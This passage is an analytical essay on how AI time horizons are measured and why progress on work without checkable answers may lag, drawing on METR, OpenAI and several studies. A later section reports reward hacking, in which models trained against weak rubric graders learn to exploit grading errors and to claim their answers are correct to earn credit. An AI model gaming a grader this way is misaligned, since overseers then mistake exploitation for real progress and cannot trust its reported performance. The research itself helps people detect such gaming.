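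The study's own trend gives equally strange results. Its fitted equation implies a 50% horizon of about 30 hours for the best models of mid-2024 and about 1,400 hours, or eight months of full-time work, for those released in the third quarter of 2025. The 80% horizon of these later models is under five minutes. METR estimated a 50% horizon of two to three hours for GPT-5, which was released in the same quarter. The 1,400-hour figure extrapolates far beyond the data, since 99% of the tasks in the MIT study take less than five days.

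Flat curves also shorten the doubling time. If g is the yearly increase in the logarithm of the odds of success, the doubling time in months is

12 × b × ln 2 / g

For the best models in the MIT study, the yearly improvement g is 0.41 and the slope b is 0.13, which gives the published doubling time of 2.7 months. With METR's slope of 0.47, the same yearly improvement would give 9.5 months. Because the doubling time depends so heavily on the slope, the similarity between 2.7 months and the three months for competition mathematics is poor evidence that the two fields are progressing at the same rate.

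The doubling time can even make progress look faster when failures are falling more slowly. When the pass mark rises from 7 to 9, the doubling time drops from 2.7 months to 1.6 months, but the time it takes for the share of failures to halve rises from 2.2–2.8 years to 3.2–4.5 years.

If success rises with task length, as it may in the Remote Labor Index, the formula no longer gives a meaningful horizon. For a model that passes 15.8% of 11.5-hour projects, a slope of b = −0.1 would give a horizon of about 24,000 years, and the model would succeed more than half the time only on projects longer than that.

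METR's rule for other benchmarks would exclude these results, because it requires each doubling of task length to raise the odds of failure by a factor of at least 1.28, and in the MIT study the factor is only about 1.1. Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the change in success rate at a fixed task length, which was 8 to 10 percentage points a year. This measure is much less sensitive to how steeply success falls with length, and it still uses human completion time to compare models on work of the same length.

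## Do AI systems lag where work needs judgement?

Judgement here means choosing between options that no test can rank, such as which experiment is worth running. In November 2026, METR and OpenAI each published evidence on how well AI exercises judgement in AI research. METR found models weak on two tasks that call for it. OpenAI's agents fail at much more of the company's real research work than benchmarks would suggest. However, a lot of that work is programming, and poor judgement is only one possible reason for the failures.

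### METR's judgement tasks

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added longer tasks to METR's time-horizon suite and included two tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America reports the results of both. In the first, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored them. METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful.

Designing an evaluation is a demanding test of judgement because the designer has to decide which ability is worth measuring and foresee how a model might score well without having it. No program can check these decisions in advance. METR's staff are well placed to judge the designs because they would use them.

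METR rates the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This rating is compatible with the first result if a design can be competent without being one METR would want to use.

Newsroom America's article does not give the number of designs or say how human designs scored. If METR had rejected 20 designs, for example, the true share of useful ones could still be as high as 14%. METR's staff might also reject most of their colleagues' ideas, just as the software maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their projects had already merged.

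In the second task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Philosophers disagree about which arguments are good, so the result depends on whose scores count as correct. If the reference scores came from people with a similar education to the human participants, those participants would have an advantage even if their judgement were no better than the models'.

Neither result gives a time horizon or a doubling time, and the labels do not show the size of the gap between "clearly below" and "borderline above". Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative evaluations but said a fuller understanding requires much more work.

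### OpenAI's record of its own research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, updates a September report of the same name. It covers tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents in their daily work. For these tasks, OpenAI estimated how long a person would have needed and how often the agents succeeded on their own:

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
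|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Both the times and the success rates are estimates, so they are less reliable than METR's timed trials and automatic scoring. Experts' time estimates for METR's tasks were often wrong by a factor of two or more, which is enough to put a task in the wrong row of the table.

The success rates count only work that agents did without help. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*, the September report found that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks. Some apparent successes may also be failures. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

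Success varies much more between kinds of work than between the two lengths. The figures below come from OpenAI and from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT:

| Kind of work | Success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of models | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
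| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

TechRadar gives rates for three broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

### A rough 50% horizon

The two rows of success rates by length are just enough to estimate a time horizon for each month if we treat every task in a row as having the same length. We use the geometric midpoint of each range, which is √(2 × 4) = 2.83 hours for the shorter tasks and √(4 × 8) = 5.66 hours for the longer ones.

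In March, the odds of success were 0.23/0.77 = 0.30 on the shorter tasks and 0.13/0.87 = 0.15 on the longer ones. Doubling the length halved the odds, so the slope of the success curve was b = 1. The 50% horizon was therefore

h = 2.83 × 0.30 = 0.85 hours,

or 51 minutes.

In October, the odds were 0.85 and 0.54. Doubling the length divided them by only 1.58, which gives a slope of 0.66 and a horizon of

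h = 2.83 × 0.85^(1/0.66) = 2.2 hours.

The horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. This figure is rough because rounding the success rates to whole percentages is enough to put the doubling time anywhere between four and six months, before accounting for errors in the estimates themselves.

Better models may not explain all of the growth. iXBT reports that agents' work rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days for each day a researcher worked, and that by mid-October more than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once. If agents spent longer on each task or made several attempts at it, they could have succeeded more often even if the models had not improved.

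AI agents handle shorter tasks in real research work at OpenAI than in METR's software benchmark. OpenAI's agents reached 2.2 hours in October, while METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, more than five times as long. The October figure is close to METR's estimate for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and the March figure of 51 minutes is close to its estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. On both dates, the agents' performance on research work at OpenAI was a little over a year behind the benchmark.

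Time horizons grow at a similar pace in OpenAI's and METR's data. The horizon in OpenAI's data grew 2.6-fold in seven months, and at METR's doubling time of four months it would have grown 3.4-fold. Errors in OpenAI's time estimates probably affect the growth rate much less than the length of the horizon, as ErnestScribbler found for METR's data.

### Naam's argument from 80% horizons

Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* argues that charts like METR's are badly misleading about real work. Naam, a futurist and novelist, had already expressed scepticism about self-improving AI in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). Using an 80% success rate throughout, he compares real work inside AI companies with extrapolations of METR's trend and with *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario of very rapid progress.

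By his calculation, the 80% horizon for real tasks is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, which published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon. He estimates what METR's benchmark would show for the latest models from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In METR's sample, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five points on that index. This method gives horizons of roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as their horizons for real tasks. The *AI 2027* scenario overestimates the length of real tasks by a factor of more than 100.

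Naam acknowledges that exponential growth would soon close a 100-fold gap, which is about seven doublings. The 33-fold gap at OpenAI is five doublings, or 20 months at METR's pace. His more important claim is therefore that horizons on real work are not growing that fast. He finds that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. Google's chart covers only one period, so it cannot show whether growth there was slow too.

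The success rates for March and October support both Naam's slow growth at 80% and the much faster growth at 50%:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The two doubling times differ because the curve became shallower, with the odds of success rising 3.6-fold on the longer tasks but only 2.9-fold on the shorter ones. A shallower curve predicts more failures when extended to very short tasks. This slows the growth of the 80% horizon, even though agents improved at both task lengths in the data.

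This makes the 80% trend very uncertain. Depending on rounding alone, the 80% horizon could have fallen by a quarter or more than doubled over the seven months. The trend also depends on the choice of curve. In METR's tests, the curve that best predicted results on new task families used the same slope for all models. If we use the average slope of 0.83 for both months, the 50% and 80% horizons both double about every three and a half months, and the 80% horizon rises from 7 minutes to 28.

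Naam's estimate draws on more of OpenAI's data, including monthly success rates at different task lengths, so it does not depend on these two rows alone. It agrees with the October figure of 16 minutes partly by chance, because he starts from a lower number and raises it to allow for unclear requests and faulty tools. Still, his claim that the 80% horizon is minutes long is well supported, whether the figure is 16 or 28, though his claim that it is growing slowly is much less certain.

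The size of the gap is also doubtful. Naam's comparison uses a benchmark horizon of about nine hours, which he extrapolates from another index, but the longest 80% horizon he reads from METR's chart is four hours. The horizons at Google and OpenAI also fall between 2 and 30 minutes, a range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that longer software tasks are barely more difficult for AI. If that also holds for the companies' own tasks, agents that complete 80% of nine-minute tasks would do almost as well on half-hour ones. Partly for this reason, Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading time horizons alongside plots of difficulty against human time.

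### Context

Part of the gap may arise because the two measurements use different people's completion times. METR's task lengths are based on how long capable newcomers take, whereas OpenAI's estimates may refer to researchers who already know the code and the project. Naam acknowledges this and says METR estimated that newcomers take up to 10 times as long. In Kwa and colleagues' comparison, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers.

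Multiplying OpenAI's 2.2 hours by 5 to 18 gives 11 to 40 hours in newcomers' time. That range includes METR's 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and Benjamin Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the best models in November, so context could explain the whole gap at 50% success.

However, the maintainers' data also suggest that newcomers might need a fixed amount of extra time, about 80 minutes, to learn the code. This would have very different effects on the two horizons:

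| OpenAI's agents in October | Established worker's time | With 80 minutes added |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 2.2 hours | 3.6 hours |
| 80% horizon | 16 minutes | 1.6 hours |

Naam's gap of 33 times at 80% would shrink to between five and six times, but growth would look slower. Adding 80 minutes to the 50% horizon in both months makes it rise from 2.2 hours in March to 3.6 hours in October, doubling in about ten months instead of five. The context argument can therefore make Naam's estimate of the gap look too high while supporting his view that progress in real work is slow.

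### Task selection

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of tasks involving code for running finished models. If monitoring makes up 60% of their work and this code makes up the rest, they succeed at 57% of all tasks. If researchers start to trust agents with more of the difficult code and monitoring falls to 40%, overall success drops to 47%, even though the agents are no worse at either kind of task.

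This could explain slow growth at 80% success, particularly if researchers gave agents harder but not longer tasks. Progress could also look faster than it is if researchers learn which requests fail and stop making them, as users of Claude probably do. OpenAI could find out which effect is larger by rerunning a fixed sample of the March tasks with its latest agents.

### Unclear requests and faulty tools

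Some delegated tasks would fail however good the agent was, because the request was ambiguous or impossible or the agent's tools broke. Naam raised OpenAI's 80% horizon to allow for this and found that his conclusions changed little. If such tasks are a fixed share f of the total, they cap the observed success rate at 1 − f, as a grader who rejected that share of good work would. Dividing the observed rate by 1 − f corrects for them.

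OpenAI's two rows give these results for different values of f, which are only illustrations:

| Tasks that could not succeed | 50% horizon in October | Doubling time at 50% | 80% horizon in October | Doubling time at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 hours | 5.0 months | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 10% | 3.0 hours | 4.4 months | 26 minutes | 9 months |
| 20% | 4.1 hours | 3.9 months | 44 minutes | 6 months |

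The correction matters most for strong models at high success rates. As agents approach the limit of 1 − f, their success rates cannot rise much further, so an uncorrected 80% horizon makes their progress look slow.

A share of 20% may be too high, and the correction still leaves the 80% horizon under an hour. It could explain much of the difference in pace between the 50% and 80% horizons, but only part of the gap between real work and the benchmark. The correction may also remove too much, because failures on unclear requests are partly failures of the agent. An established worker often handles such a request by asking what it means or guessing correctly.

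### Judgement and messiness

Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. This comparison changes two things at once, because real tasks are both harder to check and messier, with incomplete instructions, unreliable tools and connections to other work.

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that METR's benchmark is too unrealistic to show whether AI could replace human workers. He quotes Kwa and colleagues' list of differences between their tasks and real ones. Only one of the differences he quotes is about judgement: automatic scoring limits how open-ended a task can be and reduces the need for value judgements. The others concern messiness. METR's tasks do not involve working or competing with other agents, seldom require careful use of limited resources, and rarely punish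 mistakes severely.

Judgement and messiness can occur separately, as these examples show:

| | Tidy task | Messy task |
|---|---|---|
| A program can check the result | Solving a self-contained programming problem | Repairing code in a large live system |
| Experts must judge the result | Scoring a philosophical argument | Choosing a team's next research project |

Comparing tasks within a column shows the effect of judgement, and comparing them within a row shows the effect of messiness. METR's philosophy task comes closest to isolating judgement, since a reader presumably needs little more than the argument. OpenAI's record mixes all four kinds of task.

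Its results do not show a simple divide between checkable work and judgement. Agents do well at communication and at answering technical questions, although no program can fully mark either. They do worst at writing code for running finished models, even though tests can check much of the result. That code has to work within a large existing system, so the low success rate is more likely due to messiness than to the need for judgement.

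This pattern has other possible explanations. Answering a question may take much less time than changing a large system, and OpenAI's rates by kind of work do not separate short tasks from long ones. People may also overlook a mistake in a fluent explanation more easily than one that stops a program from running, which would make communication look more successful than it is.

The category most like METR's evaluation-design task is building environments for training and evaluating models, where agents had a success rate of only 29%. This work requires both judgement about what to test and a lot of programming. To tell which caused the failures, OpenAI would need to record whether each failed environment crashed, which is an engineering failure, or ran correctly but measured the wrong ability, which shows poor judgement.

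Tasks that depend most on judgement are scarce in OpenAI's data. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the company sorted agents' work into six phases, from choosing research directions to communicating results. High-level planning remained rare, and according to Free Press Journal, writing research and infrastructure code was by far the largest use. Researchers may have kept the planning because agents do it badly, or because they enjoy it and would keep it even if agents did it well. Since they seldom delegate planning, OpenAI's overall success rates show very little about how well agents can do it.

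Researchers' accounts provide more direct evidence. According to iXBT, OpenAI staff credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Those who worked on safety and on post-training, the later stages of training, credited people with all the main ideas. Some who worked on pre-training, the first and largest stage, had developed solutions with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and one said Codex had suggested important ideas.

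Staff also considered themselves better than AI at choosing promising research directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. They have seen the agents' work up close, but they may overrate their own ability. One pre-training researcher doubted that people's advantage in picking ideas would last long.

Agents can still be very valuable when people supply the judgement. When OpenAI asked staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. According to Naam, METR estimated that Anthropic's internal index of model capability rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, and judged that AI-assisted research was probably the main reason by October 2026. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that higher spending and other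 inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration, but they did not determine how much came from AI.

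## Why might progress be slower without checkable answers?

AI companies improve their models partly by rewarding successful attempts at tasks, which is much easier when a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. Time horizons might therefore grow more slowly for legal drafts and clinical notes than for software and mathematics. Experiments partly support this argument, but they also show that models can learn open-ended work from other kinds of reward.

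### How models learn from rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and receives a score, called a reward, for each attempt. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that scored higher. In a common version, the model writes several answers to the same question, and training compares each answer's reward with the average. If every answer gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

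Reinforcement learning takes a very large number of rewards. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two fairly small models on mathematics for 200 steps. Each step used 512 problems with 16 answers to each, so one training run needed about 1.6 million rewards, which a program supplied by checking the final answers.

Experts could not do the same job at a reasonable cost. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* took a median of 4.7 minutes to score an answer with a rubric. At that speed, 1.6 million scores would take about 128,000 hours and cost $45 million at $349 an hour. The experts in *GDPval* spent over an hour on each comparison, so 1.6 million comparisons would take about 800 years of full-time work. Cheaper raters may not help, because people without the relevant expertise can't certify expert-level writing (*Aligning Autoresearch*, 2026).

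The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, lists five properties that make it easy to train AI on a task:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can be checked at once.
- The result of the check closely reflects the quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them.

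Mathematics problems with a known answer have nearly all of these properties, while a contract has few of them. Wei proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easy the task is to verify. His main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them so far. But researchers choose benchmarks partly because they are easy to check, so this is weak evidence about progress on other work.

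### Why longer tasks make the problem worse

Models succeed less often on longer tasks in most fields, and grading errors do more damage when success is rare. Suppose a grader passes 10% of bad work and rejects 10% of good work, and the model makes 16 attempts at each task:

| Attempts that are good | Tasks with both good and bad attempts | Passed attempts that are good |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Nearly 100% | 90% |
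| 10% | 81% | 50% |
| 1% | 15% | 8% |

When only 1% of attempts are good, most tasks produce no good attempt to learn from. A company with a program that reliably checks answers can generate more attempts until some succeed. With the imperfect grader, 92% of the attempts that pass would be bad. Random grading errors would average out over enough attempts, but consistent ones would not, so if the grader tends to pass long, confident memos, the model learns to write them.

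Expert grading also takes longer as the work gets longer. If reading time is proportional to task length, a fixed budget covers half as many rewards each time the length doubles, and one thirty-second as many after five doublings. If the training argument is right, growth should therefore start slower and keep slowing down.

Long tasks are harder to learn from even when a program checks them. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that models trained around the time of OpenAI's o1 gained less than one bit of information per 10,000 tokens (short pieces of text) they generated. In response to a related analysis, Epoch AI's *how persistent is the inference cost burden* cautions that there is little data on scaling up reinforcement learning, and that reinforcement learning has probably become substantially more efficient since o1.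 The time horizons METR measures on software tasks have kept growing quickly, so this inefficiency has not yet stopped progress on checkable work.

### Checking work in progress

Checkable answers can help a model while it works, as well as during training. A model writing a program can run tests, find its mistakes and try again, but when it writes a memo, it may not notice that it has misjudged the client's main concern.

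Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that in early 2026 the 50% horizon was about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas as on METR's suite. METR's tasks also have checkable answers, but the model often can't check its own answers. The article suggests that losing this ability shortens the horizon much more than losing checkable answers altogether. If so, the lack of training rewards may explain less of the gap than the training argument implies. These estimates are one researcher's judgement, based partly on his own experiments with very large software projects.

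### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

Progress without checkable answers need not be slower if skills learned in mathematics carry over to other work. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open-weight model, only on mathematics problems. Cheng and colleagues later used problems from the same collection to train that model and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. The table shows how much each score changed, in percentage points:

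| Test | Qwen (Huan and colleagues) | Qwen (Cheng and colleagues) | Gemma (Cheng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics | +42.7 | +18.8 | +2.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | +10.9 | +5.9 | +0.3 |
| GPQA Diamond, science | +15.1 | +4.9 | −2.2 |
| HEAD-QA, medical questions | +2.6 | +0.9 | −0.5 |
| CoQA, questions in conversation | +18.2 | +41.8 | +26.3 |
| IFEval, following instructions | +0.8 | −6.6 | −1.2 |
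| HaluEval, spotting invented facts | +5.0 | −6.7 | −1.0 |

Training on mathematics helped Qwen with programming and science, but hardly changed its medical scores. The large gains on CoQA may partly come from Qwen learning to answer in the expected format, since the original model scored only about 10%. The two studies have conflicting results on whether the training made Qwen better or worse at following instructions and spotting invented facts.

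The type of training matters too. When Huan and colleagues trained the same model to imitate worked solutions instead, its score for following instructions fell from 69% to 42%.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mainly changes which problem-solving strategies a model prefers. On 240 questions, the trained Qwen model used an average of 2.66 different strategies per question, down from 3.24. This change in preferences helps on new tasks that need the strategies training favoured, and hurts on those that need strategies it made rarer. For example, careful step-by-step deduction might help with a tax calculation, but not with deciding how aggressive a letter should be.

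In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found less transfer. They compared 18 open-weight models with the same models before reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87% in the fields the models had trained on and fell by 3.19% in others. In a controlled experiment, they trained copies of a small model separately on mathematics, programming and other subjects. Skills transferred between mathematics and programming, but not from either to law, finance or medicine.

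All three studies used models far smaller than the leading ones and tested them mostly on short questions with known answers. They show that transfer to professional work can't be assumed. None measured how well a model drafts a contract or a clinical note.

### Rubrics as rewards

Developers can also train directly on open-ended work by having a model grader apply a rubric. Experts write the rubric or a good answer once for each task, and the grader can then score any number of attempts. This greatly reduces the expert time needed.

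In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical questions. For each question, GPT-4o used a reference answer to write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini graded the model's attempts against it. The trained model scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench than one trained on the same grader's 1-to-10 scores without a rubric.

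In a smaller experiment with 3,500 HealthBench questions, training with rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers led to a score of 35.9%, about the same as the 34.8% from human-written rubrics. Training without a rubric or reference answer led to 23.9%. When the model wrote the rubrics without the reference answers, the score was only 32.0%. Experts' knowledge therefore still mattered, even though experts did not mark the attempts.

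GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in both training and testing, so some of the improvement may reflect its preferences. A similar experiment with science questions is more convincing because the final test, GPQA Diamond, was multiple choice. Training with rubrics raised accuracy on that test by up to 7% compared with training without them.

The best evidence for rubric rewards comes from human judges. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, experts preferred the trained model's research plans to the original model's in 70% of comparisons. Training on medical research plans also improved plans in machine learning and other sciences, so skills can transfer between open-ended fields. But the experts judged only the plans, not any research based on them.

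Developers already use model graders to train models on tasks without checkable answers, though the rewards are less reliable than when answers can be checked. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on an open-weight model, describes training with program-checked rewards on some tasks and, on those without checkable answers, with a model grader that compares each response with a fixed reference.

### Learning to please the grader

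A model can raise its reward by exploiting a grader's mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either a weak or a strong grader. At regular intervals, they looked at the criteria that the training grader had newly marked as met, and counted a mark as wrong if three leading models all rejected it.

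| | Weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong grader (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong new marks in medicine | 39% at first, 65% at the end | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Wrong new marks in science | 63% at first, 75% at the end | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score after medical training | Peaked at 0.293, then fell | Reached 0.316, still rising |

With the weak grader, the training reward kept rising after the quality of the answers had stopped improving. The grader often gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion or implied a required statement without making it. The pattern held for models up to four times as large.

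Gunjal and colleagues used this same weak grader in both training and testing, so their results may overstate the benefits of rubric rewards. However, Mahmoud and colleagues' weak grader also produced some real improvement before the decline.

A stronger grader solved only part of the problem. After medical training with the strong grader, the three leading models rated the trained model's answers better on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but rated the original model's answers better on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. Training had made the answers more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

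The rubrics may explain this, because about 90% of their weight was for things an answer should include. Someone writing a rubric can easily list the facts a medical answer needs, but can't list every false or irrelevant statement it might contain. However, the judges were all AI models and each setting had only one training run, so it would be useful to repeat the comparison with doctors as judges.

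Models can even earn credit by praising their own work. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model regraded answers that claimed to be correct, with instructions not to reward such claims alone, and the average rubric score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a partial remedy, which is to remove a random 30% to 50% of the criteria from the reward at each training step so that a model can't rely on exploiting the same ones.

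*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that rewards from automatic checks also usually capture only a narrow part of quality. This is one reason maintainers rejected many software patches that had passed the tests.

### How this inflates a time horizon

If researchers measure a time horizon with a grader similar to the one used in training, they may mistake exploitation for progress. Suppose a model truly succeeds at 30% of one-hour tasks, both before and after training. The grader always rejects 10% of good work, but the share of bad work it accepts rises from 10% to 40% as the model learns what it likes. With a slope of b = 0.6, the 50% horizons are:

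| | True success | Observed success | True horizon | Observed horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 34% | 15 minutes | 20 minutes |
| After training | 30% | 55% | 15 minutes | 84 minutes |

The observed horizon doubles twice even though the model is no better at the work. If horizons normally double every four months, this looks like eight months of progress.

Testing on new questions does not remove the problem. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) trained models on 4,000 HealthBench conversations and tested them on the remaining 1,000. Models can't memorise the test answers this way, but they can still learn habits that HealthBench rubrics generally reward. Grading by experts who had no part in the training would be a better test.

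### Checkable parts of professional work

Companies can also use reliable rewards to train models on the checkable parts of professional work, such as drug doses and citations.

This can make progress look fast at first and slow later. Suppose judgement takes one fifth of the time in every legal task, and a model's 50% horizon for judgement alone is two hours. As the model improves at the checkable parts, its horizon for whole tasks rises towards ten hours, because a ten-hour task contains two hours of judgement. After that, the whole-task horizon can grow only as fast as the horizon for judgement.

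### Three possible growth patterns

The arguments allow three patterns for work without checkable answers:

- The time horizon grows at the same pace as for checkable work, but from a lower level. This would happen if skills transfer well or rubric rewards keep improving.
- It grows more slowly, because good rewards are scarce and become scarcer as tasks get longer.
- It soon reaches a plateau, because models learn to satisfy graders without improving the work.

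Suppose the horizon is ten hours for checkable work and one hour for other work. A tenfold difference is log₂(10), or about 3.3 doublings. If both horizons double every four months, the horizon for other work stays about 13 months behind.

If the horizon for work without checkable answers doubles every eight months, it reaches ten hours after 27 months. By then, the horizon for checkable work is about 1,000 hours, so the gap has grown from tenfold to a hundredfold. An eight-month doubling time is plausible if the Redwood article is right that judgement in many fields improves mainly through pre-training, where progress is two to three times slower than AI progress overall.

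The next table compares these patterns with a plateau at two hours:

| | Now | After 8 months | After 16 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable work | 10 hours | 40 hours | 160 hours | 640 hours |
| Other work, same pace | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours | 64 hours |
| Other work, slower pace | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
| Other work, early plateau | 1 hour | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |

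To tell these patterns apart, researchers would need to measure both horizons repeatedly, using the same tasks, expert judges and pass mark each time. The ratio between the horizons stays at ten if both grow at the same rate, and increases if the horizon for work without checkable answers grows more slowly. In a plateau, that horizon stops rising over several generations of models while the one for checkable work keeps growing.

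Telling these possibilities apart could take years. In this example, slower growth and a plateau look identical after eight months. If each estimate of the ratio could be wrong by a factor of two, researchers also could not distinguish a tenfold gap from a twentyfold one at that point. After two years, they could easily distinguish a tenfold gap from an 80-fold one.

So far, AI progress on OpenAI's research tasks seems to be keeping the same pace as on checkable work but from a lower level, at least for the 50% horizon. However, those tasks include a lot of checkable programming. Different kinds of uncheckable work may also follow different patterns. A reader commenting on *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* predicts that AI will automate work that is merely expensive to check much sooner than other hard-to-verify work. A company can pay for more checking, but paying more won't make experts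 agree on a matter of taste.

A strict pass mark can also make steady progress look like a plateau. In *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, 12 models released over about three years each made three attempts to reproduce an AI safety experiment. Almost every attempt failed until GPT-5, when most succeeded. But the number of requirements met, out of 14, had been rising since GPT-3.5. This was only one task, and mostly a programming one. Experts could similarly record how much correction each failed legal memo or clinical note needs, which would show whether models are getting closer to the pass mark.
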